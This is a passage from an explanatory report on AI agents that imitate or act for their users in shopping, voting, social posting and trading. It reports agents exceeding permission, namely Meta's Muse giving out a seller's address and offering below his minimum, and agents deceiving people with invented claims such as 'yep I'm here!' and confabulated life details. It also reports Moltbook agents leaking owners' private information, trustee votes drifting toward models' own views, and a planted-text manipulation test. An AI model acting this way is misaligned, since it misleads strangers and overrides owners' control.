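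Shopping logs also lack the two benchmarks that make survey scores interpretable. Researchers can ask a survey question again two weeks later, but they can't return a shopper to the same page in the same state of mind. Nobody knows how often people would repeat their own clicks, so 41% could be close to the limit or far below it. The second benchmark, the average answer for each decision, is hard to calculate because shoppers see different pages, and the nearest substitute is swapping personas.

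Some logged actions aren't worth reproducing. Lu and colleagues note that people make typos and semi-random clicks that they might not repeat. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, add accidental scrolling, and argue that training a model to match every step teaches it this noise. They instead compare whole sessions, checking whether the model clicks and buys about as often as the real person and looks at the same kinds of product. A stray click then has little effect on the score, but a model also gets partial credit if it buys a different pair of sandals from the one the person bought.

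Logs show that agents often fail to predict when a shopper will leave without buying. Most surveys would miss this serious error because respondents are expected to answer questions about a product, while shoppers can give up at any point. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 missed 35 of the 40 occasions on which people left without buying, and two other models never predicted leaving. Lu and colleagues found that models without extra training also bought too often, perhaps because developers train and test them on completing tasks. An agent with this tendency and access to its user's credit card would buy things when the user would have bought nothing.

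## Agents that vote as a person would

A voting agent's mistakes affect more people than a shopping agent's, because its vote counts towards a shared result. In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed using voting agents in a system he called augmented democracy. In an ordinary election, a citizen chooses between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, and she may dislike parts of every bundle. Under augmented democracy, she would tell an agent what she thinks of a few policies, and it would vote on the rest for her, including ones she had never considered.

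Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose the same for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote these shares. Some now let investors pick a ready-made voting policy, but no such policy is likely to suit an investor who supports climate proposals except in the industry she works in. Under the proposal, investors would answer multiple-choice and open questions when they join and again when their views change. A language model would then estimate the probability $\pi_i$ that investor $i$ would support a given company proposal, and the fund would add up the estimates:

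$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i \pi_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the investor's share of the money in the fund. If Ruth owns 60% and her agent puts her support at 0.9, while Omar owns 40% and his agent puts his at 0.2, total support is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, or 62%. The fund could cast either 62% of its votes in favour or all of them. Each agent would report its vote and its reasons to its investor, who could correct it.

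Fulay, Demir and colleagues present no experiment to test their proposal. They rely partly on research by Christopher Small and others, which found that models could predict people's votes on new statements from their votes on earlier ones.

### Predicting choices among Brazilian policies

The most detailed test of augmented democracy uses data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It appears in Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), in a chapter first published with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo as *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers saw pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes and chose the one they preferred in each. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each, among 67 policies.

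The researchers put half the volunteers in a training set and the other half in a test set. For each choice in the training set, they wrote a prompt that described the person's politics, age, sex, education and location, then gave the two policies and the one the person had picked. One prompt described a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree, living in Rio de Janeiro, who preferred curbing tax evasion to privatising more state companies. They included every pair in both orders. They fine-tuned six language models on these prompts, then gave the models descriptions of the people in the test set and asked which policy each person had chosen.

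LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 50.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always choose policies from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's programme and conservatives always choose Jair Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose between a policy from Lula's programme and one from outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same programme, but the models were right on 65% to 77% of those pairs.

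These results are weaker evidence about twins than they seem. The models had no information about a test volunteer's own positions, so two people with the same description got the same predictions. The models were also trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies, and could have learned only which ones were popular. Neither baseline rules this out, because the bundle rule ignores popularity and BERT's score suggests that it didn't learn which policies were popular. A better baseline would always pick whichever policy the training group liked more.

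In another test, Gudiño-Rosero gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's own choices, but measured only how well the results matched the whole group's ranking of the policies. The match was better than when the model had only demographic facts. This is encouraging for the proposal, but it doesn't show how often an agent would have voted correctly for its user.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists. Brazucracia had more liberal than conservative volunteers, but the gap remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of each. All six were also more accurate for people with a college education than for those without, and Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in survey twins. Three models were more accurate for younger people. Some models gave the same answer for less than 70% of pairs when the two options were swapped, so the order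 of the options would often have decided the vote.

Ballots with many options are harder still. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested models on US presidential elections and on a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose local projects to fund. The personas for Aarau included people's political interests and the kinds of project they favoured. When options were compared two at a time, the models' choices matched people's 84.5% of the time in the US elections, but only 28% of the time on a hypothetical Aarau ballot and 6% on the real one. The winning projects matched much better, at about 70% under two counting rules designed to represent voters proportionally.

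### Wrong votes and a correct total

A vote total can be right even when many of the votes are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose agents vote on a new cycle lane on behalf of 1,000 people. They wrongly vote yes for 70 renters and 10 homeowners, and wrongly vote no for 10 renters and 70 homeowners. The total is correct, although 160 of the votes are wrong.

| Group | People in favour | Agents' votes in favour | Wrong votes |
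|---|---|---|---|
| 500 renters | 300 | 360 | 80 |
| 500 homeowners | 240 | 180 | 80 |
| Everyone | 540 | 540 | 160 |

The result is exactly right, but 160 agents voted the opposite way from the people they represent. Anyone using the agents' votes to study the town would also conclude that 36% of homeowners want the lane, when 48% do.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found almost this pattern among real voters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political attention of 1,978 Americans who had voted for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016. The model predicted about 330 individual votes incorrectly, but its overall vote split was off by 0.1 percentage points. It underestimated Clinton's support among men by about 9 points and overestimated it among women by about 9 points.

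Even random errors don't always cancel out so neatly. If 800 of 1,000 people are in favour and agents get a random 16% of votes wrong, they record 128 supporters as opponents and only 32 opponents as supporters, so the total in favour falls to 704. Random errors pull any lopsided vote towards an even split, which makes the total easier to get right in a close election.

The errors Qi and colleagues found weren't random. When they asked Claude about each voter five times, it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters, so taking the majority answer corrected almost none of the errors. Averaging the answers instead of rounding them to a single vote also made little difference, though in principle it could matter a lot. If everyone in a group has a 60% chance of voting yes, rounding turns the group's support into 100%.

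Changing what the model knew about each voter had a larger effect. Leaving out gender reduced Claude's largest gender error in 2020 from 10.7 points to 6.2, with no reliable loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made it underestimate Democratic support among Black voters by 18.5 points, when its estimate had been within one point. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native Americans from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though that group had only 89 people. Developers can't count on fixing such errors by removing sensitive facts or asking the model to be fair.

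### Delegates and trustees

So far, a correct vote has meant the one the person would have cast. Political theorists call a representative who votes this way a delegate. A trustee instead votes for what he thinks is best for the people he represents, even if they disagree. Edmund Burke defended this role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

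Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each. GPT-4o wrote 100 biographies of imaginary Americans. For the delegate role, the researchers asked each model how the person would vote on a policy. For the trustee role, the model instead scored how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores:

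$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. An $\alpha$ of 1 counts all thirty years equally, and a lower value gives more weight to the near future. Suppose the policy is a fuel tax and the voter drives a van for a living. The model might score a yes at 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and a no at 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. Yes wins by 360 to 315 if $\alpha$ is 1, but no wins by 111 to 95 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score, and averaged the results.

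Each model was also asked for its own view of every policy, without being given a biography. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustee votes that favoured the long term moved towards the model's own view.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
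| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for increasing immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for Republicans, whose votes matched the model's view 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee instruction. Agreement with the model fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

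On five policies where experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation, most trustee votes moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This shift is the study's main argument for trustees, but the models' own views matched the experts' on all five policies, so the votes may have moved towards what the model already favoured, as they did on immigration, rather than towards the evidence. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a policy on which the model's own view is wrong.

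Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check the delegate votes against real votes or tell whether the trustee votes served anyone's interests. The 19% for Republicans may be too low, since Qi and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between some groups of voters.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues hope for an agent between the two roles, one that votes as the shareholder would if she had time to study the question. Researchers could test such an agent by thoroughly briefing some shareholders and comparing their votes with their agents' predictions.

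### Voting for people who don't vote

Voting agents could be useful because few people vote on most of the questions open to them. Companies face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year, and one investor's stake rarely justifies reading them. When the fund manager Vanguard piloted a programme that lets investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible joined. Participation has since grown more than sixfold, to over half a million people, according to Vanguard (2026), but they still choose a general policy rather than vote on individual questions. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission now allows managers of index funds to stop voting, copy how other shareholders vote or let their investors choose. If more managers let investors choose, more investors will face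 ballots they have no time to read.

Even a mediocre agent may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise abstain. An agent that votes as she would with probability $a$ is worth $2a - 1$ votes to her side on average, because each wrong vote cancels a correct one. At 70% accuracy that is 0.4 of a vote, compared with none if she abstains. Majumdar and colleagues found that agents could bring the result in Aarau closer to what full turnout would have produced, especially when they voted for people likely to abstain. But these people had actually voted, and the researchers selected them by traits such as low trust in institutions, so real abstainers may be harder to predict.

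By the same formula, agents that are more accurate for some groups give those groups more voting power. If agents were right 80% of the time for graduates and 65% for everyone else, a graduate's agent would be worth 0.6 of a vote and anyone else's 0.3. Agents can also be accurate on average while consistently voting against some people's wishes. If 80% of people favour a policy, an agent that always votes yes is 80% accurate, but for the other 20% it is worse than abstaining.

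Gudiño-Rosero warns of political deskilling, in which citizens who trust their agents stop trying to understand what they are voting on. The agents would then work less well, because they depend on people having views and keeping them up to date. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) raises this problem for online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. An agent could vote while a member is on holiday, but a member who trusts it too much may not notice that circumstances have changed and her instructions are out of date. Fulay, Demir and colleagues think that agents might instead draw shareholders in, by explaining surprising votes and pointing out proposals they would care about. Small investors who never vote also have little skill to lose compared with citizens who follow politics.

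Bias in a shared model is a more serious objection, because adding voters doesn't average it out. Claude's total for 2020 in the study by Qi and colleagues was off by 3.1 points. In a two-way vote with 10 million agents, an error of that size would put 310,000 votes on the wrong side. Such a bias could tilt an election even if the agents helped most of their users. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash recommend parties to 6,022 Germans based on their policy preferences and priorities. Most would have voted closer to their views by following its advice. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested the left-wing Die Linke or its breakaway party, the BSW.

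Agents that read the same documents also share a weakness to manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero planted a single hostile text among the opinions that a model was summarising for a group. This changed the summary's position (in favour, against or undecided) in 57.9% of cases, and defences reduced the figure to 20.2%. The experiment didn't involve voting, but the author of a ballot proposal could try to manipulate every agent that reads it by planting similar text.

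In another chapter of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero builds agents that write statements of position for members of the Swiss parliament but don't vote on their behalf. Each agent receives the member's actual vote instead of predicting it, because Gudiño-Rosero considers it "highly unrealistic" to expect a lawmaker to let an agent vote alone on national decisions.

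## Agents already posting and trading for their owners

People already let agents post on social media and sell their belongings, while voting agents are still mostly a proposal. These agents use their owners' real files and accounts, and a mistake can cost an owner money or send a stranger to their door. A survey can't reproduce that access or those risks. But everyday use seldom leaves a record of what the owner would have written or paid without the agent, so researchers have to judge indirectly how closely the agent resembles its owner.

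### Owners and agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to talk to each other. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model. Someone might use an OpenClaw agent for weeks to sort files and draft emails, then let it join Moltbook, where it runs on a schedule, reading other agents' posts and writing its own. The owner claims the agent by posting a message on X (formerly Twitter), which publicly links the agent's Moltbook account to the owner's X account.

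In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these links to compare 10,659 agents with their owners. They collected the agents' posts from the site's first week and up to ten recent tweets by each owner, then measured 43 features of the text in both. The features covered subject matter, such as mentions of cryptocurrency; values, such as words to do with loyalty; feelings, such as angry words; and style, such as capital letters. For each feature, they ranked the owners and agents separately and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

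| Kind of feature | Features with a reliable correlation | Median correlation | Strongest reliable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 of 6 | 0.101 | 0.166 (cryptocurrency) |
| Values | 6 of 7 | 0.043 | 0.061 (political leaning) |
| Feelings | 10 of 12 | 0.064 | 0.153 (negative tone) |
| Style | 16 of 18 | 0.077 | 0.174 (capital letters) |

The resemblance is real, because it disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned agents to owners. But it is slight, with a median correlation of 0.067 across all 43 features. If owners' and agents' scores followed bell curves, then for two owners picked at random, the one who scored higher on a typical feature would also have the higher-scoring agent about 52% of the time. For capital letters, the feature with the strongest correlation, it would be about 56%.

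Luo and colleagues also combined the features into one score per pair. Zero means no resemblance, and a negative score means the agent tended to be high on features where its owner was low. The scores averaged 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.253. If they roughly follow a bell curve, nearly 40% of agents had a negative score. Agents can therefore resemble their owners more than chance would predict on average, even though readers can learn almost nothing about a particular owner from the agent's posts.

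Noise in the measurements lowers these figures, because the typical agent had written only two posts and tweets are short. Among owners with ten tweets, the correlation for cryptocurrency rose from 0.166 to 0.219. People also write differently on Twitter than on a forum, and nobody knows how closely the owners' own forum posts would have matched their tweets. Luo and colleagues suggest that one person's style correlates at about 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms, but the paper they cite for this is about how film characters adapt to each other's way of speaking.

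The agents also shared a cheerfulness that rankings don't show. On average, 70% of an agent's posts had a positive tone, compared with 36% of its owner's tweets. An agent with a gloomy owner was a little gloomier than other agents, but probably still more cheerful than its owner. Very few agents or owners took a clear political position. In the 29 pairs where both did, the correlation was 0.676. That is far higher, but the group is tiny, and the researchers selected it because both sides had talked about politics.

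### How the resemblance might arise

The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that some owners asked for an agent like themselves, since they can set its character in private files. Luo and colleagues couldn't see these files, so they looked at the half of the agents that had no public description on Moltbook and found about the same resemblance, with a median correlation of 0.074. Agents that resembled their owners in feelings also tended to resemble them in style and values. The researchers think the resemblance most probably builds up through ordinary use, as the agent takes in its owner's messages, documents and corrections.

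This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. An agent with no public description may still have detailed private instructions. An owner who wrote "I'm a blunt crypto trader, be like me" would make his agent resemble him in subject, tone and style. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such instructions.

A smaller experiment shows how much the private files can affect an agent's behavior. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They left one agent on the default settings and changed one thing in each of the others: its personality file, its language model, or its operating rules and memory.

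The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. Changing only the personality file produced averages from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely but with certainty, to 261, for one designed to explain things. Changing the model produced averages from 96 to 216 words, and changing the rules and memory produced a narrower range, from 66 to 93.

The personalities were invented, so the experiment can't show whether a file describing a real person would make an agent behave like that person. Each setting had only one agent, and the researchers told the personality agents to follow their file in every session. But the differences were so large that files that outsiders couldn't see might easily explain correlations as small as those on Moltbook.

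The default personality file in this experiment includes the line "You're not the user's voice". If most owners kept a line like that, their agents hadn't been asked to imitate them, so the weak resemblance on Moltbook is a poor guide to how well an agent could imitate its owner if told to.

### Who was writing the posts

Some posts may resemble an agent's owner because the owner wrote them or told the agent what to write. Moltbook was meant for agents only, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind its claimed 1.5 million agents, and reporters who found that people could post directly as any agent.

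Li looked for signs of human intervention in the timing of posts. An agent left alone wakes on a fixed schedule, so it should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes the intervals less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well above 1.

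Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to classify, 36.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human intervention. Another 26.5% scored below 0.5, which suggests that the agent was running on its own, and the rest were unclear. When a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned. This supports Li's interpretation, since owners who were actively running their agents would notice the return first. However, an agent can also post irregularly on its own, for example if it checks the site and finds nothing worth answering.

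When Luo and colleagues removed the 2,142 agents in their sample that scored above 1, 32 of the 37 reliable correlations remained. This is only partly reassuring, because the score requires at least three posts and only 4,197 of their agents had that many. The filter removed about half of those agents and kept all 6,462 that had too few posts to score.

They also split the agents that had enough posts into a more regular half and a more irregular half. The regular half still resembled their owners on 26 of the 43 features, and the irregular half on 32. Human steering probably accounts for some of the resemblance, but not all of it.

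### Owners' private lives in agents' posts

An agent that knows a lot about its owner can also reveal personal information. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku, read all 44,588 posts and flag any that revealed personal information about the owner beyond the agent's public description. It flagged 14% of the posts with high confidence, and 34.6% of the agents had written at least one of them. Three-quarters of these posts revealed something about the owner's work. About 12% of all agents revealed something about their owner's location, 4% something about money and 1% something about health. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. Another mentioned its owner's rants about a partner who breathed too loudly.

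Two of the researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts and judged 12% to be false alarms. They didn't check whether the details in the rest were true, and a model can easily make up an owner's troubles.

It is also uncertain how many owners had approved of the disclosures. Luo and colleagues point out that 47% of the flagged posts were negative or mocking about the owner, which few people would have requested. But their tone-classifying program labelled only 1.2% of the posts neutral, which is hard to believe when most of them mentioned something as ordinary as a job.

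Agents that were more like their owners were slightly more likely to reveal something about them. A one-standard-deviation increase in overall resemblance was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of at least one disclosure, or 3.4 points among owners with ten tweets. The measures of resemblance and disclosure overlap somewhat. For example, if an owner tweets about cryptocurrency and works at a crypto firm, an agent that posts about his job will both resemble him and disclose where he works. The researchers adjusted for how often each agent mentioned its owner, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

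Even if the link is weak, a fuller record gives a twin more to reveal as well as more to imitate. Telling the agent to be discreet may not be enough to prevent leaks. The default personality file that Wilson and colleagues used also includes the rule "Private things stay private", although the owners on Moltbook may have changed it or had an earlier version.

### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let agents buy and sell their belongings for real money for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting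 anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. By contrast, laboratory tests of bargaining agents mostly use invented goods that nobody has to hand over or keep.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market with the same people but no real exchange of goods. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let Anthropic compare how the same person and goods fared with a stronger and a weaker agent.

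People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those differences matter because the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates use only completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

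The participants' ratings didn't reveal the gap. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus averaged 4.05 while deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Averages near 4 could include unfair deals, since a 1 and a 7 also average 4, but people's satisfaction with their deals didn't differ reliably between the models either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

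The price an agent gets is a measure of how well it serves its owner but not of how closely it resembles them, since nearly any seller would rather have $65 than $38. The instructions about how to negotiate come closer to testing resemblance. One employee wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those asking prices, aggressive instructions had no reliable effect on what people's agents charged. They had no reliable effect on what the agents paid either. The agents could change how they talked, and when an employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent spoke like one. If the hard bargainers would have got better prices than the gentle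 ones in person, the agents removed much of that difference, but this can't be checked because Anthropic didn't have the employees bargain for themselves.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic found it a bit uncanny that Claude had arrived at "such an accurate model of someone's preferences". The agent had evidently found something he liked, but Anthropic doesn't report whether he had mentioned snowboarding in his interview or how many snowboards were for sale, so the choice may have needed little insight. It is also the only such match described among 186 deals. The purchase failed as an imitation of what he would have done. He knew he owned that snowboard and would hardly have bought the same one again, but the agent lacked that information.

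When agents lacked facts, they sometimes made them up. One agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply by saying "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic describes details like this as confabulated, and suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Everyone in Project Deal knew they were dealing with agents, and the day with the dog went ahead.

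### The keyboard sale

Invented details are more serious when the other person doesn't know they are dealing with an agent. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes Muse's exchange with a man who asked about a keyboard.

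Muse told the buyer that the item was still available, agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and after 20 minutes he gave up. An hour later Muse sent an apology in Robb's name, saying that he had "got tied up and missed you completely". Robb knew nothing about this, and the buyer thought he was talking to Robb the whole time.

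The messages sounded natural enough that the buyer had no reason to doubt them, but they made false statements about where Robb was and what he had been doing. Robb himself could hardly have made that mistake, even if he often answers surveys inconsistently. The tests in earlier sections supply the situation, and the agent only has to predict what the person would say or do. An agent in use also needs current facts about its owner, which interviews and writing samples don't contain. Even an agent that copied Robb's writing style perfectly would have needed to check with him before saying that he was at home.

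Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports for the Associated Press that Robb later traced the shared address to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace account, which contained his pickup address. He thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports Meta's response that Muse usually asks for permission. Robb's broad permissions let Muse make decisions he would have wanted to make himself.

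The price of another item gives a clearer test because Robb had set a minimum, and cases from everyday use rarely include such a record of what the owner wanted. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less, and Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. Robb also says Muse accepted lowball offers, but this is weaker evidence because sellers sometimes take a low offer to get rid of something.

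One sale also can't show how often such errors happen among the millions of people who have set up Muse. This error became known because Robb has an audience and posted about it. If an agent sounds a little warmer than its user, or settles for a few dollars less than the user would have, the error is unlikely to make the news, and the user may never notice it.

Agents that ask for approval could supply some of the missing evidence, because users show what they would have done differently when they edit or reject a draft. But people who see a draft first may accept wording they would never have chosen, especially if they have started approving by reflex. A better test would have users write their own replies to a random sample of real messages before seeing the agent's.

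## Whether people can tell if an agent represents them well

Most users judge an agent by reading its output and deciding whether it sounds right. Allaire did this before he opened his twin to Circle's staff, and users do it whenever an agent asks them to approve a draft. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse prices, but prices depend partly on the market. People might be better at judging whether an agent shares their views, since nobody has more experience with those views.

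### Twelve people and their energy agents

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested this with 12 people in the UK, who helped write agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description. Each person then corrected and expanded the description in an hour-long interview. One wanted it to mention a health condition that made turning down the heating risky. Another said she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows.

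The person and the agent then answered the same three scenarios. If the answers were far apart, the software rewrote the description using what the person had just said, and the agent tried again.

Later, the participants answered questions about five new scenarios, and Fell put the same questions to their agents separately. In the same survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. They hadn't seen the agents' answers to the new scenarios, so they were judging from the interview.

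On the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one took a different side almost every time. An agent and its person held strong, opposing views only once, but milder disagreement was common.

The agents resembled one another more than the people did. When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. The agents were also more decisive. People sometimes chose neither option, which no agent did, and the agents more often held their views "strongly". One participant described her view of a proposal as a "50/50 grey area", but her agent had said yes, with conditions.

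The agents also gave more abstract reasons than the people did. They appealed to choice, transparency or their "core values", while people mentioned a sick child or a television programme. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents discussed the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents had no personal details on the subject to draw on. An energy company that consulted these agents would have overestimated support for slower charging.

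Agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed. The description hardly matters on these questions because one generic answer suits nearly everybody.

### Why the participants approved

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interview repaired bad answers as they came up, so most participants left having seen their agent succeed but not knowing how it would do on anything else. Some repairs were also very narrow. Agents kept supporting a social tariff (cheaper energy for households that struggle with bills) until their descriptions explicitly included the person's preference for other kinds of help. One agent corrected in this way opposed a similar proposal in the later survey, but by then its person was neutral.

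Participants may also have wanted the agents to do well because they had helped make them. People also readily accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a demonstration Bertram Forer published in 1949, students each received what they thought was a personal character sketch. Most rated it accurate, although Forer had given everyone the same one. An agent that favours choice and transparency will seem reasonable to almost any user, and a user who sees only her own agent can't know that the other eleven agents favour them too.

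The study gives better evidence that participants' approval of their agents diverged from the agents' agreement with them than it does for Fell's explanation. It had no comparison group whose agents were written without their help, so it can't show that helping to write an agent raised participants' trust in it. Fell also didn't show participants the answers of somebody else's agent, which would have tested for the Barnum effect. Nobody answered the new scenarios twice, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, especially on a subject that most people rarely think about. Fell chose the 12 participants for variety, used one model, and warns against generalising from the numbers. The uniformity of the agents is the finding most likely to hold up, because much larger studies have also found that agents' answers vary less than people's.

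### Preferences that people form while answering

Several of Fell's participants thought their agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their minds. One man had opposed automated control of household appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that he objected only to other people having control, so the agent seems to have helped him work out what he thought. Another participant wanted the social tariff to vary by time of day, partly so that people wouldn't "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent pointed out that households on the tariff might struggle to change when they use power. The participant said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", even though it had objected to what the participant had just said.

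Both reactions make sense if people often have no settled preference and form one while answering. They may also not know how they formed it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. People who can't identify the reasons for their own choices can't easily check an agent's account of those reasons.

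People may even fail to notice that a choice isn't theirs, an effect known as choice blindness. In the original experiment, participants chose between photographs of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

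Opinions on moral questions are only somewhat harder to swap without people noticing. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When people turned the page, a slip of paper came off the form, which reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

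Participants noticed about 41% of the reversals straight away. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. About a third of the reversals went unnoticed even among ratings of 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment during a Swedish election. The researchers altered voters' survey answers to put them in the opposing political camp, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes.

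Wu's own experiment is closer to approving a draft. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI-written replies and chose the better one. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they had to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised a rejected reply for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. The participants had no stake in the texts, so some may not have cared enough to object, but the same is true of many users approving a routine email.

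Even so, people seem to have some views of their own. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar test in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) and found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. People also repeat most of their survey answers when researchers ask again, which would be unlikely if they made them up each time.

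The experiments also differ from most uses of an agent, because a user reading a draft knows that she didn't write it. An agent's stored memory is more like the altered survey. If it contains a note that she prefers morning meetings, she may agree and even explain why, whether or not she ever expressed that preference.

### Friends and colleagues as judges

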